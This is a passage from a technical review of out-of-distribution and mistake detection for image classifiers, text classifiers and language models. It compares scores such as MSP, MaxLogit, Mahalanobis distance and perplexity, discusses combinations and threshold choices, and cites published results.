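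They found that in many networks, the weakest direction that still has an effect is almost exactly the one that raises all logits equally, a change that softmax ignores. This suggests that MaxLogit gets its signal mainly from the largest logit and much less from a shared rise in all of them.

Their method, ActSub, divides the directions into a decisive group and an insignificant group, so that the two parts of a familiar feature vector have about the same average length. It applies SCALE and the energy score to the decisive part. For the insignificant part, it measures the average cosine similarity to the nearest training pictures. It then multiplies the two scores, after rescaling the similarity and raising it to a power tuned on validation outliers. On the ResNet-50, the AUROCs were:

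| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE on all features | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| SCALE on the decisive part | 84.9% | 93.6% |
| Similarity in the insignificant part | 67.5% | 92.7% |
| ActSub, both parts | 84.2% | 97.0% |

On far-OOD images, ActSub beats each of its components by more than three points. On near-OOD images, the gain over ordinary SCALE comes from removing the insignificant directions. Adding them back as a second score slightly lowers the AUROC but improves FPR95 from 56.4% to 52.6%.

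The split also contributes less than one would expect from the separate results. When ActSub computed the similarity from all the features, it still reached 84.1% on near and 96.0% on far out-of-distribution inputs. On a ViT-B, ActSub scored 77.1% and 90.6%, well above SCALE but below relative Mahalanobis distance, which scored 80.1% and 92.6%.

### Combining finished detectors

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) searched 28 existing detectors for sets that work well together. Some of these detectors pair the same output score with different activation edits.

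The simplest combination rule is a vote, which flags an image if at least half of the detectors flag it. A second rule computes the share of in-distribution calibration images that are no more unusual than the new image on every detector. A third estimates the same share with a fitted formula called a copula. A fourth arranges the calibration images' scores in nested shells and flags a new image whose scores fall too far out.

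When the copula method combined more than two detectors, the best formula treated them as independent and multiplied their percentiles. With two detectors, for example, a picture more unusual than 80% of familiar ones on both gets 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, while a picture at 99% on one and 50% on the other gets 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495. This rule favours agreement between detectors, whereas taking the minimum of their familiarity scores can flag a picture that is very unusual on just one.

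The table compares the best single detector with the best result from any rule and search method. For the last column, the researchers made a shortlist using substitute outliers and combined the detectors with copulas.

| Test | Best single detector | Best combination | Copulas, shortlist from substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.7% | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 93.3% | 96.8% | 96.7% |
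| CIFAR-100, near | 80.4% | 82.2% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 86.6% | 90.7% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.8% | 88.3% | 86.6% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 93.0% | 95.8% | 92.6% |

When choosing detectors for the copulas, one of their search methods always included at least one that uses activations and one that uses logits. For near-OOD images on CIFAR-10, for example, it chose nearest neighbours and the energy score, but that pair did no better than nearest neighbours alone. Combining more than four detectors brought almost no further benefit.

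These gains are probably larger than an engineer could expect in practice. Novello and colleagues used half of each OOD set to choose the detectors and the other half to test them, so they chose the detectors using the same kind of outlier that appeared in the test. Even in the last column, they used real OOD images to make the final choice from the shortlist. The best single detector also benefits from hindsight, because no detector was best on all six tests.

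### Do the signals have to fail on different inputs?

Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of unfamiliar pictures, and an alarm goes off when either fires. If both detectors miss the same pictures, the alarm still misses 20%. If their misses are independent, it misses only 4%, but it also raises more false alarms.

A similar calculation applies to adding scores. Suppose two scores each have an AUROC of 80% and follow bell curves with equal spread for familiar and unfamiliar pictures. If they are uncorrelated within each group, their sum has an AUROC of 88%. With a correlation of 0.5 the sum reaches 83%, and with a correlation of 1 it stays at 80%. A low correlation isn't enough, though, because adding uncorrelated pure noise to one of these scores with equal weight lowers the AUROC to 72%.

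*CORE* argues that its two signals fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the features. This doesn't follow, because values along perpendicular directions can still be correlated. For example, the x and y coordinates of the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) are perfectly correlated.

The paper plots two examples, in which the correlations between the two signals are 0.30 and 0.40. Its supplement lists the correlations separately for familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and these range from 0.05 to 0.49. The plots may mix the two groups, which would raise the correlation because both signals tend to be lower for unfamiliar pictures.

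Correlation between the two signals doesn't predict the benefit of combining them well. The WideResNet had the highest correlations, 0.49 on familiar pictures and 0.30 on unfamiliar ones, yet it gained the most from the combination, 3.6 points. The ViT-B had correlations of at most 0.10 and gained 2.0 points. With only five classifiers, this is weak evidence against the paper's suggestion that correlated signals explain CORE's lower ranking on the WideResNet.

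The individual results for ActSub show more directly how two signals can make up for each other's failures. These are AUROCs on four far-OOD sets, again with a ResNet-50:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE on the decisive part | 98.7% | 96.5% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 94.8% |
| Similarity in the insignificant part | 91.8% | 87.4% | 82.1% | 98.3% | 89.9% |
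| Both | 98.5% | 96.4% | 94.4% | 97.7% | 96.7% |

The combination scores less than a point below the better component on every set, yet it has the highest mean. An engineer who knew that all unfamiliar inputs would be textures should use the similarity alone. Otherwise, the combination is safer because it avoids a loss of about nine points on Textures. Combining two strong scores doesn't always raise the mean. When Zöngür and colleagues combined NNGuide with SCALE directly, the mean was 95.5%, slightly below the 95.7% that SCALE reached alone.

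## Does flagging unfamiliar inputs catch a classifier's mistakes, and where should the alarm be set?

Most of the tests so far graded detectors on how well they separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but the person running the classifier may care more about whether its answers are right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it stops. They call the inputs that a network classifies correctly its model scope, and they call flagging all other inputs out-of-model-scope detection. Other researchers call this failure detection.

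### Four cases

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the network's answer can be right or wrong:

| Input | Answer | Example | To detect unfamiliar inputs | To detect mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | An ordinary dog, labelled "dog" | pass | pass |
| Familiar | Wrong | An ordinary dog, labelled "cat" | pass | flag |
| Unfamiliar | Right | A strongly brightened dog, labelled "dog" | flag | pass |
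| Unfamiliar | Wrong | A frog, labelled "dog" | flag | flag |

Guérin and colleagues use "unfamiliar" broadly, to include brightened, blurred and deliberately altered pictures of known classes. If only new classes counted as unfamiliar, the network would get every unfamiliar input wrong, because the right answer would not be among the classes it can output.

They regard out-of-distribution detection as a stand-in for detecting mistakes. A stand-in is useful when the real goal is hard to measure, but a labelled test set shows directly which predictions are wrong. The term "out-of-distribution" is also vague. At one level of added brightness, a ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of the pictures correctly, so it is unclear whether those pictures should count as out-of-distribution.

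### A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues tested how many mistakes a perfect out-of-distribution detector would stop. They simulated one by using the true labels to flag every unfamiliar image and pass every familiar one. They used two network architectures, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers. They tested each of the six resulting networks on three sets of new classes, three kinds of image change and three kinds of deliberate attack, for 54 tests in all.

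In the tests with new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's mistakes, all of them on familiar pictures. It missed a larger share in the tests with changed or attacked pictures, where it also flagged many correct predictions.

The 7% depends on the share of new pictures in the test. Suppose a network is right on 92% of familiar pictures, and a test has 10,000 familiar and 10,000 new ones. The network makes 800 mistakes on the familiar pictures and 10,000 on the new ones, so the perfect detector stops 93% of all mistakes. If only 100 of 10,000 pictures are new, the network makes 792 mistakes on familiar pictures, and the same detector stops 100 of 892 mistakes, or 11%. The published figure therefore greatly understates the case against relying on such a detector where new classes are rare.

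### Which monitors changed rank

The same study compared six real monitors. Four used the classifier's outputs (MSP and the energy score, each with and without ReAct's feature clipping), and two used its activations (Mahalanobis distance and the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues). For each pair of monitors, Guérin and colleagues used a statistical test to check whether one did consistently better than the other across the 54 tests.

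The methods ranked differently for catching mistakes than for catching unfamiliar inputs. The box monitor caught the largest share of mistakes but not of unfamiliar inputs. ReAct's benefits were also clearer for mistakes, with both MSP and the energy score.

These results don't show that one family is better. A monitor can catch the most mistakes just by flagging the most pictures, and Guérin and colleagues describe the box monitor as the most conservative of the six. They set the thresholds of the other five using the correct answers and did not test MaxLogit.

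They also tested Henzinger and colleagues' practice of building boxes only from correctly classified training pictures. With their ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, for example, this excluded 127 of 50,000 pictures. The practice raised the average share of mistakes caught from 75% to 77%. Average precision stayed at 68%, although the statistical test showed a slight loss.

### Softmax confidence and the ambiguous dog

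Softmax confidence looks much better when the aim is to catch mistakes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that MaxLogit and Mahalanobis distance were among the best scores when the new classes differed plainly from the known ones. They mostly lost that advantage when the classes were more similar, and softmax scores widely beat them under covariate shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) summarises four studies of failure detection, including the one by Guérin and colleagues, as agreeing that no modern detector beats MSP. ReAct's gains make that slightly too strong, but *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at this task.

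The earlier example of the ambiguous dog shows that a score can be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs but useful for detecting mistakes. The picture's MSP of 0.62 was too low for a familiar input, but it is a useful warning that the network may have chosen the wrong breed. If the network's confidence is well calibrated, it is wrong on 38% of pictures with that score. MaxLogit passes the picture whether the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs or mistakes.

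Yang and colleagues found the same effect on a large scale. They built ImageNet-OOD, a set of 31,807 pictures from 637 new classes, using the same source as ImageNet-1K so that the two sets would differ in little except their classes. They tested nine detectors, including MaxLogit, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance, on 13 networks. The newer detectors were hardly better than MSP at finding the new classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that these detectors had scored better on older benchmarks by not flagging familiar pictures that the network misclassified. This raises a detector's score for finding new classes but lowers its score for catching the network's mistakes.

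### When an unfamiliar input matters anyway

Flagging an unfamiliar input may be useful even when the classifier gets it right. Yang and colleagues point out that a system that keeps learning needs to find new kinds of object so that people can collect and label examples of them. Softmax confidence alone can't distinguish a new kind of object from a familiar one that is hard to classify.

Safety engineers have another reason to flag unfamiliar inputs, which Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) call a precautionary principle. Under this principle, the system rejects inputs unlike its training data even though the network may handle some of them well. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which Guérin co-wrote, they give these inputs a separate monitor, which they would base on the input itself. An odd activation or logit may come from a strange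 picture or from the network misreading an ordinary one, so they count both output scores and activation monitors as tools for detecting mistakes.

They tested the idea on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the planned limits. Another checks four properties of the picture, such as brightness and the amount of edges. The third is a box monitor on the logits of each detected runway. The network made a mistake on 20.2% of the 2,212 ordinary test pictures. These percentages follow from the published rates:

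| Monitor | Pictures flagged | Mistakes caught | Flagged pictures with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Picture properties | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Boxes | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the mistakes, which Dario and colleagues stress as evidence that they complement each other, but flagging 40.8% of the pictures at random would have caught about 41%. On ordinary pictures, only the boxes did much better than chance.

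The result reversed when the researchers degraded the pictures. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 82% of pictures. The monitor of picture properties flagged all of them, while the boxes caught only 6% of the mistakes, probably because a network that misses the runway produces no detection for the boxes to check. In heavy fog, however, the monitor of picture properties flagged 95% of pictures although the network was right on 71%. Dario and colleagues accept these false alarms because such conditions are rare, but they consider the overall rate of false alarms too high for safety-critical use.

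### Using two scores

If detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting mistakes need different signals, an engineer can use two scores with separate thresholds. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a prediction only if one score indicates that the input is familiar and another indicates that the answer is trustworthy. They show that improving one kind of detection can harm the other. On CIFAR-100, training with CutMix made handwritten digits easier to detect as out-of-distribution but made MSP worse at detecting the network's mistakes.

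Adding an out-of-distribution score to MSP helped notably on far-OOD inputs but only marginally on near-OOD ones. Even these gains may be overstated, because Li, Sha and colleagues report the best F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) over all pairs of thresholds on the test data. A second score can't lower that figure, since its threshold can always be set to accept every input.

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports a clearer case of two methods catching different mistakes, in a classifier of brain recordings. Adding recordings with an altered sampling rate cut accuracy from 80.5% to 67.5%. On this mixture, MSP rejected more than 10% of the samples but barely improved accuracy, while SITN, an out-of-distribution detector, kept accuracy at 80.7%. MSP did improve accuracy on familiar recordings, and using both methods gave the best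 results overall.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) doubt that output scores or activation monitors can reliably identify new classes. Output scores mostly measure uncertainty about which known label is right, and this uncertainty is also high for some familiar pictures because several labels fit them. Detectors separated such pictures from those in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Activation monitors measure distance from familiar features, but training doesn't push a classifier to learn features that its own classes don't require. When the researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs were much like those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

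A linear classifier was trained on features from both familiar and unfamiliar pictures to estimate how much information the features contain. Ordinary monitors aren't trained on the unfamiliar pictures. Even with this advantage and the largest DINOv2 network, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed below 95%. This limit applies to linear detectors on the last hidden layer, so earlier layers might still contain useful information.

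### Familiar classes in unfamiliar styles

In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, Zhang and colleagues also counted as familiar the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C, the restyled pictures of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of the same classes. They kept the standard test's unfamiliar pictures. For most detectors, near-OOD AUROC was more than ten points lower than in the standard test.

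The next table gives AUROCs for three detectors on a ResNet-50. SHE compares a picture's features with stored features from the training pictures, and GradNorm uses the network's gradients.

| Detector | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |

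MSP's performance fell more than SHE's in both groups, so these results don't suggest that a change of style harms activation monitors more than output scores. But they cover only one detector from each family on one network, which is too little to support a general conclusion.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They compared ImageNet-R with new classes that were equally far from the ImageNet-1K pictures, as measured by a separate network. Energy, ViM and ReAct responded more strongly to the change of style than to the new classes, and more so than MSP did. In one case, zooming in on an ostrich didn't change the network's prediction but sharply lowered the picture's ViM and ReAct scores relative to those of the new classes. Energy is an output score and the other two are hybrids, so the problem isn't limited to detectors that read activations.

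Detectors may miss small changes in the inputs. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested whether post-hoc detectors could recognise covariate shift on a vision transformer. The detectors were close to chance on slight shifts, but ViM, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours reached AUROCs of 85% to 87% on stronger ones. An operator who only wants to find new classes would count these detections as false alarms.

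Some of those alarms would be useful. The ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of the standard familiar pictures correctly, but only 54.4% of the full-spectrum ones. The network therefore misclassifies nearly half of the pictures that a detector should pass in this test, and a monitor for mistakes should flag those. The full-spectrum AUROC may fall partly because the detector is responding to mistakes.

Better training helps with both problems. AugMix raised full-spectrum accuracy to 57.5% and SHE's near-OOD AUROC to 69.7%, the best that Zhang and colleagues found, while MSP reached only 63.1%. MOS, a training method that arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, dropped the least from its score on the standard test, going from 72.9% to 66.2%.

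Li, Lu and colleagues advise engineers to decide first whether they want a network to classify accurately under changed conditions or to flag the change. Outlier exposure, which trains the network on stand-in anomalies, improved detection on most of their tests with new classes but lowered accuracy under covariate shift by more than ten points.

### What a 95% threshold does

Whichever target an engineer chooses, the monitor needs a threshold. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a common choice, which is to set the threshold so that about 95% of familiar inputs pass. This can produce many false alarms.

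Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, 1% of them unfamiliar, and the threshold passes 95% of the familiar inputs and 67% of the unfamiliar ones. That miss rate is realistic, since Li, Lu and colleagues measured an average above 60% for MSP, MaxLogit, energy and entropy on ImageNet-1K networks.

| Inputs | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Unfamiliar | 33 | 67 | 100 |

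Only one alarm in 16 is for an unfamiliar input. Even a detector that caught all 100 unfamiliar inputs at the same threshold would raise 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be true. If 10% of the inputs were unfamiliar, the original detector would give 330 true alarms and 450 false ones.

The number of useful alarms also changes if the aim is to stop mistakes. At 92% accuracy, the network misclassifies 792 of the familiar inputs. If 200 of the 495 false alarms are on those inputs, then 233 of the 528 alarms, or 44%, stop a wrong answer.

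The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a lower threshold flags only 1% of familiar inputs but catches only 12 unfamiliar ones. This would mean 396 fewer false alarms but 21 more missed unfamiliar inputs. The change is worthwhile if missing an unfamiliar input is less than about 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. The right threshold would probably be different for a system that has a doctor recheck flagged scans than for a car that brakes at every alarm.

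### Choosing a threshold before the threat is known

An engineer would like to tune the threshold on the kind of input that will cause trouble, but usually doesn't know what that will be. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much this matters. They used MSP, the energy score, Mahalanobis distance and boxes on six networks, which makes 24 monitors, and judged them by the mistakes they caught. Each monitor faced nine threats, of the same three types as in the study by Guérin and colleagues: new classes, changed pictures and deliberate attacks. (People can craft inputs to look familiar to either kind of monitor, as Zhang and colleagues also warn.)

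For each threat, Dang and colleagues tuned the threshold on four different collections of pictures:

- familiar pictures only
- familiar pictures and examples of the threat itself
- familiar pictures and examples of the other eight threats
- familiar pictures and examples of all nine threats

They first chose the threshold with the highest F1 score. In 116 of 864 cases, the resulting monitor flagged every picture. This can happen when most of the classifier's predictions on the tuning data are wrong. If 90% of them are wrong, a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 90% and an F1 score of 95%.

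One remedy was to repeat examples from the smaller group until the two groups were of similar size. The other was to replace F1 with the g-mean:

g-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of mistakes that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of correct predictions that it passes. A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of zero, so its g-mean is zero too. In the tests, balanced F1 led to monitors that caught more mistakes, and the g-mean led to fewer false alarms.

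Tuning on examples of the threat itself gave the best thresholds. When there are none, Dang and colleagues recommend using only familiar pictures and the g-mean. Adding examples of the eight other threats did not help overall. Once those were in the tuning data, adding examples of the threat itself made no significant difference, because they were too few among the rest.

Mahalanobis distance on a CIFAR-10 network, facing one kind of attack, illustrates the effect. The g-mean gave these results:

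| Tuning pictures | Mistakes flagged | Correct predictions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 90.9% | 68.1% |
| Familiar and this attack | 87.9% | 71.3% |
| Familiar and the other eight threats | 61.3% | 84.3% |

The AUROC was 84.8% in every row, but the share of mistakes that went unflagged ranged from 9% to 39%. The same problem made the tuned monitors in Monitizer hard to compare.

Knowing which unfamiliar inputs to expect also helps in choosing which activations to monitor. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated one set of unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But on one vision transformer, the directions that worked best for one set made detection worse on others.

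Dang and colleagues also compared their thresholds with the usual one, which they set to pass 95% of correct predictions. Tuning with the g-mean gave better F1 scores and g-means, whichever pictures they used. Their statistical tests pool output scores with activation monitors, so they don't show whether one family's thresholds work better against an unknown threat.

The recommended method needs labelled pictures on which the network makes enough mistakes, which rules out most training sets. It also weights the two error rates equally, even when correct predictions far outnumber mistakes. In the example, the network is right on 9,108 of 10,000 inputs. If the Mahalanobis monitor tuned on familiar pictures passed 68.1% of these correct predictions, as it did in the test, it would raise about 2,900 false alarms.

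## Do the same comparisons hold for text classifiers and language models?

A text classifier has features and class logits, as an image classifier does, so an engineer can compute MSP, MaxLogit or a Mahalanobis distance the same way. A language model that writes summaries or answers questions has no list of classes. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a logit.

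### Classifying requests

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, compared MSP with Mahalanobis distance on requests to dialogue systems. The classifier has to recognise known intents, such as asking about the weather, and the detector has to reject everything else. They tested RoBERTa, a transformer pre-trained on general text, and a small convolutional network, training both on the known intents. The table gives the average AUROC over ten runs:

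| Dataset | RoBERTa, MSP | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | Convolutional, MSP | Convolutional, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.1% | 95.2% |
| ROSTD | 99.3% | 99.8% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| SNIPS | 95.3% | 97.6% | 93.7% | 87.1% |

With RoBERTa, the distance did better on all three datasets. On CLINC150, which has 150 intents, it reduced the share of unfamiliar requests missed from 12.5% to 7.3% when 95% of familiar ones passed. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute this to the tight, well-separated groups that RoBERTa forms. On CLINC150, RoBERTa's class averages are roughly at right angles, while the convolutional network's have an average cosine of 0.35. The convolutional network's poor result on SNIPS is uncertain because it varied by more than nine points between runs.

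Many of the remaining errors involved requests close to a known intent. For example, the detector accepted a request to read a friend's text message because sending a text message was a known intent.

That study did not include MaxLogit, but Li, Lu and colleagues tested it on a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar texts, MSP, MaxLogit, energy and entropy all accepted a large majority of the unfamiliar ones. This may be partly because "neither" is a sensible answer for almost any two unrelated sentences.

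### Scores for generated text

Let pₜ be the probability that a language model gives to the t-th token of its answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sequence likelihood of an answer with T tokens is the product of these probabilities:

sequence likelihood = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Each extra token can only lower this product, so long answers look less certain than short ones. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms:

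perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ)

An answer of two tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a sequence likelihood of 0.64 and a perplexity of 1.25. An answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a sequence likelihood of 0.36 and a perplexity of 1.05. The short answer is therefore more certain by sequence likelihood but less certain by perplexity. Because high perplexity means low confidence, a detector uses negative perplexity as its score.

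Perplexity is the counterpart of MSP. If the answer is a single token and the model picks the most likely one, perplexity is 1/MSP. Adding a constant to all the logits at a step changes neither perplexity nor MSP. The counterpart of MaxLogit would be the largest logit at each step, averaged over the answer, but researchers have more often tested a token-level energy score.

Averaging over an answer's tokens can hide a single low-probability token. An answer with 19 tokens at a probability of 0.99 and one, perhaps a name, at 0.1 has a perplexity of 1.13, about the same as an answer with 20 tokens at 0.88. Token-level scores, such as the probability of each chosen token and the entropy at each step, keep these values separate. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

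All of these scores are computed from the answer, but a language model can also compute the likelihood of the prompt. Common wording makes any prompt more likely, so some detectors compare two models. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, a 2024 paper, uses the ratio between the prompt's likelihoods under the original model and under a version fine-tuned on familiar text. Common wording raises both likelihoods, so its effect largely cancels out. Podolskiy and colleagues tested an older form of the ratio with two small recurrent networks. Its AUROC on CLINC150 was 91.4%, well below both RoBERTa scores.

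### Summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, compared perplexity with distances between embeddings, the model's internal feature vectors for a text. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC news articles and tested it on other news articles (near-OOD) and posts or conversations (far-OOD). They computed each embedding by averaging the last-layer activations over all tokens of either the input or the generated summary, then fitted a Gaussian to the embeddings of familiar texts. For the relative distance, they also fitted a background Gaussian to a large collection of web pages.

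| Score | CNN/Daily Mail (near) | Newsroom (near) | Reddit (far) | Forum threads (far) | Chat dialogues (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Mahalanobis, input | 65.1% | 79.9% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| Mahalanobis, output | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

Perplexity was worse than chance on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, so the model was usually more confident about these than about BBC articles. This may be partly because the model often summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", and it may well be confident in a stock sentence like that. The relative distance had the advantage of extra data from the web, but even without such data, the plain output distance did far better than perplexity.

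In translation from English to French, perplexity's AUROC ranged from 34% to 66% over nine test sets. The relative distance on inputs reached at least 79% on eight of them but only 39% on legal texts, whose vocabulary overlaps heavily with that of the training data. The model translated legal texts well, so failing to flag them would do little harm in a system meant to stop bad translations.

Ren, Luo and colleagues also tested how well the scores predict output quality, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For summaries of BBC articles, which were familiar to the model, the correlation with human ratings was 0.26 for perplexity and 0.05 for the relative output distance. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar texts, it was 0.30 for perplexity, 0.39 for the distance and 0.42 for the sum of their percentile ranks. The distance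 therefore barely predicts which BBC articles the model will summarise badly, but it is more useful when the inputs include unfamiliar texts.

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this design. In summarisation, perplexity again did clearly worse than Mahalanobis distance on the output, with an average AUROC of 63.8% against 86.0%. In translation, perplexity scored 72.3% and the distance 71.5%. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ because a sentence has few correct translations, while an article has many good summaries. A summarisation model may spread its probability over several good wordings, much as an image classifier does over two similar breeds of dog.

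That explanation doesn't account for the difference between the two translation studies. On texts about computing, perplexity had an AUROC of 91% in the 2026 study and 34% in the 2022 one. Both studies used the same basic transformer design and took their training data from the same source. But Ren, Luo and colleagues trained their model for two million steps, while Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000, so the amount of training may matter as much as the task.

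Averaging the activations over tokens can also make an unfamiliar text look familiar. If familiar texts have two tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and unfamiliar ones have tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), every text averages to (0, 0). Hofmann and colleagues propose AP-OOD, which learns several directions in activation space and, for each one, gives more weight to the tokens that match it. With equal weights for all tokens and as many directions as features, it reduces to Mahalanobis distance. On input texts, AP-OOD raised the average AUROC from 88.4% to 98.9% in summarisation, but only from 71.0% to 74.8% in translation.

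### Language models used as classifiers

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The models classified a text by writing the name of its class. The researchers computed MSP and energy using only the first token of each class name, such as "posi" for "positive". They computed Mahalanobis distance and cosine distance from the embedding of the input's last token. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two embeddings.

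In the table, film reviews are the familiar texts in a far-OOD test with texts from other datasets. The banking and travel tests are near-OOD, with half of the intents in each domain held out as unfamiliar. All figures are AUROCs for the smallest model:

| Familiar texts | Fine-tuned? | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | no | 99.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
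| | yes | 99.3% | 99.3% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Banking requests | no | 89.6% | 89.1% | 72.0% | 72.2% |
| | yes | 95.8% | 96.4% | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| Travel requests | no | 89.5% | 88.7% | 58.4% | 63.7% |
| | yes | 98.0% | 97.8% | 94.2% | 94.8% |

The output scores were at a severe disadvantage before fine-tuning because the model often failed to produce the class names, so the fine-tuned results are the fairer comparison. After fine-tuning, the better distance score beat the better output score by about three points on both near-OOD tests. On many convolutional image networks, by contrast, output scores did better than distance scores on near-OOD inputs.

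Cosine distance needs very little data. With one training example per class, its AUROC on banking requests was 90.5%, while Mahalanobis distance scored 50% because one example per class gives no estimate of the spread. Liu, Zhan and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to the wide range of directions in LLaMA's embeddings. On CLINC150, the average cosine similarity between two sentences is 0.47 in LLaMA and 0.999 in RoBERTa, whose embeddings all point almost the same way. But AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the texts, so even tiny differences in angle can be enough. In their results, cosine distance reached 99.8% on both RoBERTa and LLaMA when the familiar texts were newsgroup posts.

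### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

These tests define familiar text using a dataset chosen for one task. A general language model's training data include much of the web, and the developer often keeps them secret. So researchers may be unable to find text that is certainly new to the model, or to check whether a given text is new. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust only because a benchmark resembles its pre-training data.

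Training also has several stages, so *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) defines an input as OOD relative to one stage, such as pre-training, instruction training or fine-tuning for a task. For example, a medieval charter could resemble text in the pre-training data but nothing in the instruction-training data.

Researchers have replaced the original definition in several ways, such as by asking whether a request falls within the scope of a service. *SCOPE* (2026) labels a deployed service's traffic as in or out of its domain and trains a linear classifier on the language model's hidden states (its internal activations). This gives the detector a clear target but requires examples of out-of-domain requests.

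Another approach is to train a small model on data the researchers know completely. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and adds typing errors, which the original stories should not contain. The model reads single characters, so a typing error doesn't also change how the text is split into tokens.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) instead measures a statement's unfamiliarity by its perplexity. The researchers checked this measure on OLMo, whose training data are public, and found that perplexity correlated strongly with how often a statement's word sequences occurred in those data. Perplexity is useful for studying how other detectors degrade as statements become less familiar, but it can't be the standard for comparing perplexity with an activation monitor, because perplexity would score perfectly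 by definition.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compares hidden activations for famous names, obscure real names, and invented names of similar length. It also measures how often the model answers correctly, since a model may recognise a name and still get the facts wrong.

### Do probes hold up on new data?

Many recent studies try to detect wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's hidden states and on labels that mark each answer as right or wrong. Unlike a Mahalanobis distance, a probe therefore needs labelled mistakes. In these studies, "out-of-distribution" usually means unlike the probe's training data, regardless of what the language model was trained on.

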